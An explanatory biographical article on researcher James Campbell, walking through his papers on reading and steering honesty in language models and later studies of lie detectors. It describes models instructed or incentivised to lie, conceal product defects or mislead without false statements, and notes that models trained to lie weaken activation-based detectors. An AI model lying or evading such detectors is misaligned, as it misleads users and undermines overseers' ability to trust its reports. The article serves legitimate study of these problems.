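# James Campbell, researcher on honesty and interpretability in language models

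## Cornell, early research and the move into AI safety, to mid-2023

James Campbell is an artificial intelligence researcher who, as an undergraduate at Cornell University, co-wrote two papers on honesty in language models, the systems that underlie chatbots. In *Representation Engineering* (October 2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues, including Campbell, proposed reading and changing a model's high-level concepts through patterns in the numbers it computes. In *Localizing Lying in Llama* (November 2023), Campbell, Ren and Guo looked for the parts of one model that matter when it is prompted to lie. Campbell had earlier worked on the theory of neural networks and on brain scans.

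### Undergraduate research

Campbell's homepage, written before autumn 2024, has a line or two on each of seven earlier pieces of work. Only two carry dates.

In the summer of 2021 Campbell joined a research programme for undergraduates at Johns Hopkins University, under René Vidal. The subject was the mathematics of training. A neural network has a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights (θ for all of them together), and training changes them so that the error L(θ) falls. Plain gradient descent takes small steps straight downhill. Nesterov's method, from 1983, also carries over some momentum from earlier steps. If the steps shrink towards zero, the jagged sequence becomes a smooth path, the accelerated gradient flow, which in its best-known form obeys

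θ″(t) + (3/t) θ′(t) + ∇L(θ(t)) = 0.

A ball rolling downhill against friction that fades with time would follow the same equation. Campbell derived an upper bound on the weights along this path, and presents it on the homepage as the answer to an "open question" from an earlier paper, without naming the paper.

Theorists want bounds of this kind because many proofs about training hold only while the weights stay in a limited region, usually near their starting values, where a very wide network behaves almost like an easily analysed linear model. Liu, Pan and Tao posted their own analysis that same July, *Provable Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2021). In theory, momentum does not always help. According to *A Dynamical View on Optimization Algorithms of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Nesterov's method may approach the best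 solution only sublinearly (the error falls by less than a fixed fraction per step), while plain gradient descent has the faster linear rate.

The next summer Campbell worked with Yaodong Yu on out-of-distribution robustness, which is a network's ability to stay accurate on data unlike its training data, such as photographs from a different kind of camera. Their tool was the empirical neural tangent kernel, and it rests on the same near-linear behaviour. Close to some reference weights θ₀, one can approximate the network's output f on an input x by a straight-line formula:

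f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The kernel is the resulting similarity measure, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀). Two inputs count as similar if the same small change to the weights moves the network's output on both. "Empirical" means that the kernel is computed from a real, finite network, whereas much of the theory assumes an infinitely wide one. Campbell links a poster, slides and code for this project but no paper.

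Three other projects concerned the brain. For one of them, in Cornell's Computational Connectomics Lab, Campbell investigated whether the brain's responses to a large set of natural images form distinct clusters or a continuous spread. This work became a poster at OHBM, the annual meeting on human brain mapping.

The second brain project was about additive compositionality, the idea that the brain's response to a phrase equals the sum of its responses to the individual words. Each response can be recorded as a list of numbers, one for each small region of the scan. If the idea holds, a researcher could predict the response to "red barn" by adding the responses to "red" and "barn", without scanning the phrase. It may not hold exactly, because addition ignores order, so "house boat" and "boat house" would have to produce the same response although they mean different things. Campbell asked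 to what extent the brain's representations of meaning add up. The homepage gives the question and links to slides and code, but doesn't summarize the result.

In the third project, CereBERTo, Campbell pretrained two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, to predict recordings from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood flow. The aim was again out-of-distribution robustness. Researchers had already found a partial likeness between language models and the brain. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, studied which properties of a language model make its internal numbers resemble brain activity. They compared many models with the brain responses of 102 people to 400 isolated sentences, each person recorded for two hours with fMRI and magnetoencephalography, which measures the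 magnetic fields of brain activity. CereBERTo made this resemblance a training target. The homepage again does not record whether this made the models more robust.

Campbell also wrote a literature review, *Considerations of Biological Plausibility in Deep Learning*, on which learning algorithms a real brain could run. Backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, computes how much each weight contributed to an error by sending the error backwards through the network. The standard objection to the idea that the brain learns this way is that the backward pass needs an exact copy of the forward connections, and nobody has found such a copy in the brain. The review made the front page of the *Cornell Undergraduate Research Journal* and won the $300 James E. Rice Award. Campbell also came first of 155 participants in a competition that Cornell's large machine learning class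 ran on the website Kaggle.

*Representation Engineering* describes an approach that "draws on insights from cognitive neuroscience". It focuses on patterns across whole populations of neurons, whereas much earlier work on networks had looked at single neurons or small circuits. Campbell's brain projects may have influenced this approach, but his homepage does not connect the two, and any of the paper's 21 authors could have brought the neuroscience.

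### ARENA

Campbell and colleagues thank the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), "where this project was born", in an acknowledgement that is the best evidence for how Campbell came to safety research. ARENA is a training course in technical work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

*ARENA 2.0* (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023) describes the second cohort, which ran for six weeks in London from 22 May to 30 June 2023. McDougall and O'Rourke wanted participants to spend at least 240 hours on alignment, mostly on programming exercises and often in pairs. Participants spent the first five days on the basics of neural networks, including backpropagation. They spent the next eight on transformers, the design behind nearly all language models. They built one from scratch, then worked through examples of mechanistic interpretability,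 the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes. They then spent seven days on reinforcement learning, including the use of human feedback to train chatbots, and four on running large models across many processors, before finishing with their own projects. The interpretability chapter scored best in the exit survey, with a median of 9 out of 10 for well-structured material, compared with 5 and 6 for the last two chapters. McDougall and O'Rourke thought it had taken up too much of the course relative to other approaches to alignment.

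The acknowledgement does not give a cohort, but the second fits best, since the third began in January 2024 and Campbell and colleagues had submitted the paper on 25 November 2023. One final project in the second cohort used probes (explained below) to look for "truth directions" in GPT2-XL, an older language model, a method close to the later paper's. McDougall and O'Rourke do not name the people who did it. Campbell's account on the code-sharing site GitHub, jam3scampbell, has a copy of the ARENA 2.0 course material pinned to its front page. Ren, Campbell's co-author, lists two related items on the same site: "going through" the ARENA curriculum, including probing and path-patching, and a project on truthfulness in models. Campbell's account on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has liked two of Ren's truthfulness datasets, one of them last updated on 29 June 2023, a day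 before the cohort ended.

None of this proves that Campbell attended in person, since anyone could copy the material and study it at home, and hundreds of people followed the course online. Campbell was at Cornell, Ren at the University of Pennsylvania and Guo at the University of Maryland, so a shared course would be a natural place for them to start a project, but it is unclear from the acknowledgement which of them attended. The experiments must have come later, at least in their published form, because they use Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, after the second cohort had ended.

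Campbell's reasons for moving into AI safety are undocumented. Campbell's homepage lists alignment among current interests but has no account of how that interest began, and its blog section reads "Coming Soon".

### Layers, activations and attention heads

Both 2023 papers depend on looking inside a language model while it runs. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between positions in the text, and a second step then processes each position separately. Each step reads the current vectors and adds its output to them, so the vector at each position is a running total. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

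Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, they change with every text, so any trace of how the model handles a particular sentence has to be in the activations.

Attention happens in several heads at once. For the token at position i, a head computes a query qᵢ, roughly what this position is looking for. For position i and every earlier position j it computes a key kⱼ, which it matches against the query, and a value vⱼ, which is the content on offer. It scores each match as qᵢ · kⱼ, divided by a constant, and turns the scores into positive shares aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head's output is then the weighted average

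zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

In "The capital of France is", for example, a head at the last word might put most of its share on "France" and carry information about France forward to the place where the model has to produce the answer. Llama-2-70b-chat, the model in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, has 80 layers with 64 heads in each. Its running vector is 8,192 numbers long, and each head's output z has 8,192 / 64 = 128. (Groups of heads in this model share their keys and values, which saves memory. Campbell and colleagues note that this makes no significant difference to methods that read or replace z.)

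### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to find out what information they hold. To build one for truth, the researcher runs the model on many statements already labelled true or false and stores, say, the 128 numbers from one head for each statement. The probe multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability:

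p(true) = σ(w · z + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Training finds the coefficients w and the offset b that best separate the true statements from the false ones, and the researcher then tests the probe on statements not used in training. The language model itself does not change. Researchers often take the activations at the last token because, as *How well do truth probes generalise?* points out, the earlier text in many datasets does not determine whether the statement is true. For example, "The capital of France is" can become a true or a false statement depending on how it ends.

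The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself from the activations, and its success would then be weak evidence about the model. If a weighted sum is enough, the information must already be there in an accessible form. Even an accurate probe may be detecting something that only correlates with truth in the test data, such as how familiar a statement sounds. The model may also never use the information that the probe finds. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations during a run and check whether the answer changes.

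### Honesty and truthfulness

A truthful speaker avoids saying false things, and an honest one avoids saying things they do not believe. Campbell and colleagues take this distinction from *Representation Engineering* and apply it to models. The two properties differ whenever a belief is wrong. For example, a model might have mistakenly learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It would then answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital, which is honest but false. If it were told to lie, it would answer "Canberra", which is true but dishonest.

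A low score on a factual quiz therefore cannot show by itself whether a model is ignorant or lying, and the two faults need different remedies. Better training data might correct the Sydney mistake but do nothing about a model that knows the answer and withholds it. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) still use this distinction in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, where they write of "failures of honesty rather than accuracy". They test their method, which adjusts a model's activations as it runs, on a benchmark that scores honesty separately from knowledge. Basart also co-wrote *Representation Engineering*.

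The weak point is the word "believe", which Campbell and colleagues put in quotation marks. Researchers can't look up what a model believes. They can ask it the question under a neutral prompt and treat a confident, correct answer as a sign that it has learned the fact, or they can train a probe to see what its activations contain. The first method fails if the model is already concealing information under the neutral prompt, and the second is open to both doubts about probes.

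## Representation Engineering with the Center for AI Safety, October 2023

*Representation Engineering* appeared almost eight weeks before the Llama paper. Campbell is fourth of its 21 authors and shares an equal-contribution mark with Long Phan, Sarah Chen, Phillip Guo and Richard Ren. The first author is Andy Zou, and the last is Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. The paper lists Campbell's affiliation as Cornell, not the Center.

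Campbell claims on the homepage to have been "a primary contributor". That fits the author order, but the paper does not list each author's contributions, so it is unclear which experiments were Campbell's. The homepage also lists the paper as submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, but gives no decision, and the outcome is unclear.

### Top-down and bottom-up

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work from the bottom up, piecing single neurons and attention heads together into circuits in the hope of eventually explaining the whole model. Zou and colleagues work from the top down, picking a concept, such as honesty, and looking for a pattern across a whole layer's activations that rises and falls with it. They compare this to psychology, which people can study without first deriving it from neurotransmitters.

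Zou and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on circuits alone. The behaviour of a complex system may not be visible in any of its parts, and changing one small part often has unexpected effects elsewhere. These are general points about complex systems and don't show that circuits couldn't explain honesty, and Zou and colleagues want both bottom-up and top-down research. A year later, Zou (2024) made a more practical argument in *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, that work on small models in constrained settings was having little impact on how people monitor and control the systems they actually use.

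The top-down approach depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. In a survey of the field, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) find much stronger support for the weak version of the hypothesis (some concepts correspond to directions) than for the strong one (all do). Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether honesty has such a direction.

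### Finding the honesty direction

Zou and colleagues call their reading method linear artificial tomography (LAT). For honesty, they take a true statement, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", and put it after an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a dishonest one. They cut the statement off after each token in turn, which gives many pairs of texts that differ only in the instruction.

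They then run the model on both texts of each pair i and record the activations at the last token, h⁺ᵢ for the honest instruction and h⁻ᵢ for the dishonest one. Subtracting removes most of what the two runs share, such as anything about Libya:

dᵢ = (−1)ⁱ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ).

The factor (−1)ⁱ flips every second difference. The next step, principal component analysis, normally begins by subtracting the average, and without the flips that would delete the very shift they are looking for. The analysis finds the direction along which the differences vary most, which is the vector v of length one that maximises

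Σᵢ (v · dᵢ)².

This is the reading vector, and each layer has its own. The score of a new activation h is the dot product h · v. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, the differences might be (2, 0.1), (−1.8, 0.2) and (2.1, −0.1). Nearly all the variation is in the first number, so v is close to (1, 0), and an activation of (0.7, 0.5) scores about 0.7.

Zou and colleagues describe LAT as unsupervised, but they use some labelled examples to determine which end of the direction corresponds to honesty, because principal component analysis leaves the sign arbitrary. They often use labelled examples to choose the layer too. The method needs only 5 to 128 examples, far fewer than the thousands of numbers in an activation. They found that in a small fraction of runs on question-answering benchmarks, the main component picked up a superficial feature of the examples and accuracy fell well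 below the average.

### Three ways to steer

The simplest way to use the vector v for control is to add it to the activations h while the model runs: h′ = h + kv, where k sets the strength. A negative k pushes the model towards dishonesty. When asked for a fact about the world, one model correctly named Everest as the highest mountain, but it placed the highest mountain in the United States when the vector was subtracted.

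A contrast vector changes with the input, unlike a reading vector, which pushes in the same direction every time. The researchers run each input twice more, once with "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", and add a multiple of the difference between these two runs to the ordinary run. They have to work upwards one layer at a time, because a change in an early layer alters every layer after it. The method takes over three times the usual computation.

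The third method, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), trains the change into the model so that it costs almost nothing to run. It adds to some of the attention weight matrices W a product BA of two thin matrices, which have far fewer numbers to train than W itself. There are no correct answers in this training. If r is the original model's activation on a neutral prompt, c the contrast vector and r′ the adapted model's activation, training adjusts A and B to reduce

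‖r′ − (r + αc)‖.

The adapted model learns to respond to a neutral prompt roughly as if someone had steered it towards truthfulness. For honesty, α was 5 and training took only 40 to 80 steps.

### The lie detector and the school grade

The honesty vector distinguished new examples of the two instructions with over 90% accuracy. This is a modest test, since anyone who could see the prompt would score 100%. A more useful detector has to work when nobody has told the model to lie.

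To build one, Zou and colleagues took the negative of the honesty score at each token and summed it over the middle 20 layers, where reading worked best. They tried the vector on Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chatbot of the time. Asked what it would tell a teacher after copying a friend's homework, the model said it would confess. Asked what it would tell the police after killing someone, it said it would claim self-defence, and the readings were visibly more dishonest. (The scenario never ruled self-defence out, so even this example isn't clearly a lie.)

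In Zou and colleagues' best-known example, the model plays a student who got a D− and has thrown out the teacher's gradebook, and the teacher asks everyone to report their own grade. The model answered that it would admit to the D−, yet the detector responded slightly when it wrote the grade. They found that, at that point, the model gave A a probability of 11.3%, B 11.6%, C 37.3% and D 39.8%. It wrote D because it always output its most likely token. The three false grades had a combined probability of 60.2%, so if the software had drawn the letter at random according to these probabilities, as chatbots often do, the model would have lied about three times in five. When the prompt added that the student couldn't afford a bad grade, the model claimed a B+ and the detector responded more strongly.

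This is suggestive, because the detector picked up something that the finished answer concealed. But it also responded where the model was only discussing a lie, mentioning the temptation to claim a better grade and remarking that a B+ wouldn't be high enough to look suspicious. Zou and colleagues note that this complicates lie detection. A detector that can't separate telling a lie from talking about one would raise false alarms on any honest conversation about deception. They saw the same problem with a similar detector for immorality, which responded to "use the gun" in harmless text.

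They left a full evaluation to later research, so the paper gives no rate of missed lies or false alarms. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls the design "surprisingly effective" but notes that such studies often validate their detectors on data close to the training data.

### Does a gap between activations and answers show dishonesty?

The paper's boldest claim about honesty is based on results from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. In its MC1 version, each question has several possible answers. Under the standard method, the model's choice is the answer whose text it gives the highest probability. Zou and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives on the Llama 2 chat models. In one, they asked the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words, from "very low" to "very high". In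 the other, they used LAT to read a truthfulness score from the model's activations, with three different sets of examples.

| Model | Standard | Asked to rate | LAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

Because the activations scored much higher than the model's answers, "Representation Engineering" concludes that the low standard scores come largely from cases where the model "knowingly provides answers that deviate from its internal concept of truthfulness", which the paper calls dishonesty.

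The table doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Standard scoring measures which answer is most likely as text, and a popular misconception is likely because people often write it. The model isn't asserting the misconception, so ranking it first isn't lying. The middle column is a bigger problem for the conclusion, because it shows that asking the 70B model to rate the answers closes 29 of the 40 points between its standard score and its best LAT score. For the 13B model, asking closes most of the gap. A model that gives the right verdict when asked is hardly hiding it. LAT also uses a prompt about truthfulness, so comparing it with standard scoring changes both the question and where the researchers look for the answer.

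The 7B model's results are harder to explain. Its ratings were hardly better than its standard answers, although its activations held much more information. The model might be concealing this information, but a small model may also just be bad at using a seven-step scale. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) sorts disagreements between outputs and probes into several types, and dishonesty is only one possible explanation.

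The steering results give the claim some further support. Telling the models to be truthful did not raise their standard scores, but changing their activations did. The 13B model went from 35.9% to 42.4% with the reading vector, 47.5% with LoRRA and 54.0% with contrast vectors. The last of these was then the best result on this test and close to GPT-4's. The scores are now only of historical interest, but they show that the model had usable information that the standard method missed. Calling the model dishonest would also require evidence that it believed one answer and asserted another.

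Researchers are still studying whether "believe" is the right word. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single hidden degree of belief, inferred from a model's outputs, predicts its responses to new prompts. It did for highly capable models, and the predictions were generally better for more capable models. The word is therefore easier to defend for 2026 models than for Llama 2.

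### Levinstein and Herrmann's objections

Two philosophers had urged caution about lie detectors of this general kind at the end of June 2023, three months before the paper. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two earlier methods on LLaMA 30B. (They were on good terms with the Center: in the journal version, Levinstein and Herrmann thank it for the use of its computing cluster.)

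The first method, by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, trains a small neural network on a language model's activations for statements labelled true or false. After training on other subjects, the network was 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated those statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, worse than guessing, as if the word "not" had too little effect on the network's output. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53 and 60%.

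The other method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It looks for a probe p that gives a statement x and its negation probabilities that add up to one, while keeping away from the useless answer of one half for both. It does so by minimising

(1 − p(x) − p(not x))² + min(p(x), p(not x))².

The probes scored well on this measure but got only 50 to 57% of the statements right. Most had simply learned to recognise negated sentences.

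Better data might fix these failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann see a deeper problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is already settled, and among those, "true" picks out nearly the same statements as "true and commonly believed" or "accepted by scientists". A probe could track any of these and pass every test. Requiring consistency doesn't help, because the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't also add up to one.

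Even a probe that tracked truth might not reveal what the model believes. They imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster makes excellent predictions by reversing everything the uncle says, but these predictions are not the uncle's beliefs, because he doesn't act on them. So information inside a model counts as a belief only if the model uses it.

They add in a footnote that most of these problems carry over to methods based on principal component analysis, which would include LAT. LAT beat contrast-consistent search on six benchmarks, by 82% to 69% on average, but the philosophers' main complaint was not about accuracy. That complaint applies fully to the truthfulness vector. For the honesty vector, both texts in each pair contain the same true statement, so common belief cancels out and only the difference in instruction remains. The vector may represent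 playing a dishonest character, or obeying an order to do so, and a model that lies on its own account may be doing neither.

The steering experiments provide the best reply. If adding a vector changes a model's output from lies to honest statements, and subtracting it does the reverse, the model's later layers must be responding to that direction. Zou and colleagues report that they got honest statements "in all cases", though they don't give the number of cases. Another of their experiments shows why such tests matter. They looked for a direction that tracks how pleasant a situation is, and the one found by logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, classified situations most accurately, but adding or subtracting it hardly changed what the model wrote. The model made little use of this direction despite its accuracy, much like the forecaster in the philosophers' story.

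Steering therefore at least partly addresses the objection about use, but it doesn't show what the vector represents, since pushing a model towards playing an honest character would produce the same true statements.

### Reception and later work

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, introduced the paper to a general audience in Astral Codex Ten's *The Road To Honest AI*. Alexander retold the school-grade example and was "impressed and encouraged", but doubted that suppressing bad behaviour would be enough in the long run without understanding its causes. Alexander also asked whether turning up a "power-seeking" vector makes a model seek power or only talk about it, the same uncertainty about what a vector means. Alexander was less careful in concluding that models are lying when they "hallucinate", because the honesty reading drops when a model makes something up. The drop can't establish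 that, since the detector also responds to mere talk of lying.

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, applied LAT to newer models that reason in writing before they answer. They detected deception with 89% accuracy, and steering the models induced it 40% of the time. *Caught in the Act* (2025) reports that models encode deception in many separate directions rather than a single one, from 20 to nearly 100 depending on the model.

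Steering also turned out to be delicate. Góral and colleagues built their vectors much as Zou and colleagues had, from instructions to act honestly or dishonestly, and tested them on seven models with the MASK benchmark, which compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. Steering at a single layer lowered the honesty score of two Qwen models, in one case from 27.0 to 24.4. They did better by spreading the push over many layers ℓ, with a strength of

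exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²),

which is greatest at a middle layer μ and fades on both sides at a rate set by σ. This raised Llama 3.1 8B from 20.8 to 38.0, against 28.2 for a version of LoRRA. How they divided the push mattered a great deal: the same total spread evenly over a block of layers brought that model down to 11.9. No model reached 41 with any method, so even the best steering left a lot of dishonesty in place. Another language model did the scoring.

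In *Caught and Corrected*, a 2026 post about a paper from Glover's company, CapSen AI, Glover objects that a vector built from instructed lying, as in Campbell's Llama paper, may track obedience to the word "lie". To test this, the new experiments put four models in 48 situations with an incentive to deceive, such as selling a product with a known defect, but no instruction to do so. A language model graded about 6,900 responses, and the direction was the average activation of the honest responses minus that of the deceptive ones. When used to score deception, it ranked a deceptive response above an honest one 84 to 97% of the time.

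The team then explicitly ordered the models to hide the problem. Steering raised the share of honest responses from at most 7% to between 77 and 99%. When a request for honesty was added to the prompt instead, no more than 11% were honest. This is much stronger evidence than the 2023 paper had that such a direction controls deception the model initiates. However, depending on the model, the direction could be read in 17 to 60 layers but used for steering in only 3 to 9, and steering too strongly made the smallest model incoherent. The direction also mostly tracked concealment, so the detector tended to miss outright falsehoods that hid little.

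Deception without false statements is also a problem for truth probes. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

The broadest test of detectors so far is *Did you lie?* (Cooney and Africa, 2026), by two researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. They compared four detectors, two based on activations, on 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. All four worked better on more capable models when a prompt induced the lying. The researchers also trained 13 models to lie, and used the models' written reasoning to check that they believed the opposite of what they said. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models, according to a *Did you lie?* post by the researchers on the forum LessWrong. They conclude that current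 detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

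## Localizing Lying in Llama with Richard Ren and Phillip Guo, November 2023

*Representation Engineering* treats honesty as a pattern across a whole layer of a model. Campbell, Ren and Guo, who had all worked on that paper, then looked within layers for the individual attention heads responsible for lying. The three share equal credit for *Localizing Lying in Llama*. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gave them computing time, and they thank Callum McDougall of ARENA and Alex Mallen, another co-author of *Representation Engineering*, for advice. *Localizing Lying in Llama* appeared at SoLaR, a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at NeurIPS 2023.

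The NeurIPS site has an earlier abstract, subtitled "Experiments in Prompting, Probing, and Patching". There, Campbell and colleagues call their subject "intentional dishonesty" and say that three independent methods (probing, patching and concept erasure) identify the same five layers. The final paper is about "instructed dishonesty" and relies on probing and patching, with concept erasure in an appendix.

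Both changes make the paper more careful. The experiments don't show that the model intended anything, and the erasure result is less clear-cut than the other two. Concept erasure removes the information in a layer that a linear classifier could use to tell true statements from false ones, and the researcher then checks whether the model can still do its task. Erasing layers 19 to 23, the five the paper focuses on, did the most damage, but so did erasing layers 25 to 29. The three students also erased only the last 15 tokens, so some information about truth remained earlier in the text.

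### Getting a model to lie reliably

The statements came from a dataset by Azaria and Mitchell that covers six topics, including cities, inventions and chemical elements. To rule out lack of knowledge as the cause of wrong answers, Campbell and colleagues kept only the statements that a small model, Llama-2-7b-chat, classified correctly with a probability above 85%. They assumed that the 70B model could classify these statements correctly too.

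Each prompt had a general instruction (such as to answer "in a lying manner"), a question about one statement and, in most of the experiments, the opening words of the model's answer. The researchers supplied these opening words to correct a bias. When lying about a true statement, the model usually began with "False", but when lying about a false one, it tended to begin with filler ("That's simple! Of course..."). Looking only at the first word would therefore have greatly overcounted answers of "False". After an opening such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", the verdict had to come next, so the researchers could compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" directly.

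The best honest prompts produced over 95% correct answers, and the best lying prompts under 5%. A model that didn't know the answers would score about 50%, and on 100 statements a guesser would get five or fewer right less than once in 10²² attempts. Suppose that a model knows a fraction k of the answers, reverses all of those and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

(1 − k) / 2,

so a score of 4.4% implies that it knows about 91% of the answers. The score was low on true and false statements alike, which rules out a model that simply prefers one word.

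The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. One prompt told the model to complete the task competently and output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones. Although this described the wanted behaviour most plainly, the model mostly did not follow it and stayed 81 to 91% accurate on scientific facts. It reversed nearly all its answers when told to lie. The 7B and 13B versions were bad at lying with the same prompts.

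### Where the truth signal reverses

For the probing experiment, the students trained a linear probe on the output of every attention head at the last token, with one set of probes for an honest prompt and another for a lying prompt. They then tested each probe under the other prompt. They also compared the two probes' coefficients w and w′ by their cosine similarity,

(w · w′) / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

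In the early and middle layers, many probes transferred well, some with about 90% accuracy, and the directions were close to parallel. After about layer 23, many directions were opposed, and accuracy fell as low as 10%. A probe with 10% accuracy still separates true statements from false ones, but with the labels reversed. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the lying model first estimates whether the statement is true, then negates that estimate around layers 19 to 23.

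The early agreement is good evidence for the first half of this account. The second half has a simpler rival. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for the honest instruction and −1 for the lying one. The verdict of an obedient model is

a = s × t.

Under the honest prompt, a and t are always equal, so a probe trained there can't distinguish "this statement is true" from "I am about to answer True". They are always opposite under the lying prompt, so if the late layers only hold the coming answer, the probe will label true statements false and false statements true, even though the model has not reversed any stored belief.

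The paper's concluding section leaves open whether the flip is a "truth" bit, an "intent" bit, or something about answer tokens. The late probes can't be detecting intent alone, because s has the same value for every statement under a given prompt. An appendix gives some support to the answer-token reading. Attention before layer 40 has almost no direct effect on the choice between "True" and "False", and most of the direct effect comes from layers 45 to 75. The students conclude that late layers hold information about the response rather than the truth. But the reversal comes well before layer 40, so on this reading the model must compute its answer many layers before those that directly affect the output.

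### Patching 46 heads

To find out whether the model uses what the probes detect, the students turned to activation patching. They ran the model on a statement with the honest prompt and stored the output z of each attention head. They then ran it on the same statement with the lying prompt, and at chosen layers ℓ, heads k and positions i they overwrote the new values with the stored ones:

z(lying)[ℓ, k, i] ← z(honest)[ℓ, k, i].

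The rest of the model carried on from there. If the answer changes, something in the copied numbers was enough to change it.

They began by patching all the heads in five neighbouring layers, over the last 25 tokens. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. To narrow down the 320 heads in those layers, the students left out each head in turn while patching the rest, and checked whether accuracy on 50 statements fell. It fell for 46 heads, or 0.9% of the model's 5,120.

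Patching only these 46 attention heads raised the accuracy of the model prompted to lie from 4.4% to 83.0% on the full Scientific Facts set, compared with 96.2% when it was prompted to be honest. This worked better than patching all 320, perhaps because patching some of the others has the opposite effect.

With 50 statements, one changed answer moves accuracy by two percentage points, so a head could qualify because of a single statement. The 50 statements also came from the Scientific Facts set, so other topics and prompts are a fairer test. The last column below shows the share of the gap between lying and honest accuracy that patching closed.

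| Order to the model | Topic | Honest | Lying | Patched | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be a "deceitful" AI (2fii) | Facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 86% |
| | Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% | 33% |
| | Elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% | 62% |
| Answer "in a lying manner" (6fiii) | Facts | 99.4% | 2.5% | 98.1% | 99% |
| | Inventions | 93.7% | 7.9% | 89.0% | 95% |
| | Elements | 89.2% | 19.4% | 91.4% | 103% |
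| Answer "in an inaccurate manner" (4fii) | Facts | 96.2% | 2.5% | 44.0% | 44% |
| | Inventions | 81.1% | 11.8% | 35.4% | 34% |
| | Elements | 64.7% | 29.5% | 36.0% | 18% |

(The codes are the paper's labels for the instruction, the question and the opening words.)

The heads clearly affect lying beyond the 50 statements used to select them. Patching them almost eliminated lying with prompt 6fiii. With prompt 2fii, which was used for the selection, the patched model's 46.0% on Elements is better than it looks, because the honest model scored only 64.8%. Patching failed on Inventions. It also failed when the model was told to be "inaccurate", a test that appears only in the appendix, and the model still got most scientific facts wrong. The good results for 6fiii call for some caution, because the paper gives two honest baselines under the same label (99.4% and 93.1% on Facts, 89.2% and 59.0%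 on Elements) and doesn't explain the difference.

Patching in the other direction, from liar to honest model, was less dependable. It cut accuracy on Facts from 96.2% to 19.5% with the "deceitful" prompt, but only to 71.1% with an order to answer "in a deceptive manner". On Inventions, patching with the second prompt raised accuracy from 81.1% to 85.0%. The paper's conclusion that such interventions can "fully correct" the difference in either direction is therefore too strong.

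The number of tokens patched turned out to be just as important as the choice of heads. On Facts, with prompt 2fii:

| Tokens patched, counting back from the end | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 35.2% |
| 10 | 35.2% |
| 15 | 70.4% |
| 20 | 81.1% |
| 25 | 83.0% |

The students suggest that the reversal may come from the model manipulating the truth value at the last position. Their patching results are evidence against this, since changing the 46 heads there hardly affected the answer. The probes, which read only the last token, were probably detecting a result that the model had largely computed earlier in the text. The opening words take up about a dozen tokens, so the big jump between 10 and 15 tokens is close to where the user's question ends and the answer begins.

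### Is obeying an order lying?

Accuracy far below chance proves that the model can tell true from false and gives the wrong answer anyway. Lying is usually thought to also require an intention to make someone believe the falsehood. For example, an actor playing a liar knows the lines are false but doesn't deceive anyone.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) compares such cases to a person reading out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. Shkolnikov doesn't require a deceiver to invent its own goal, so a model instructed to lie could still count as deceitful. But it would have to favour the false answer because of its effect on the recipient. The Llama experiments don't test that, since they neither reward the model for being believed nor vary what the user knows.

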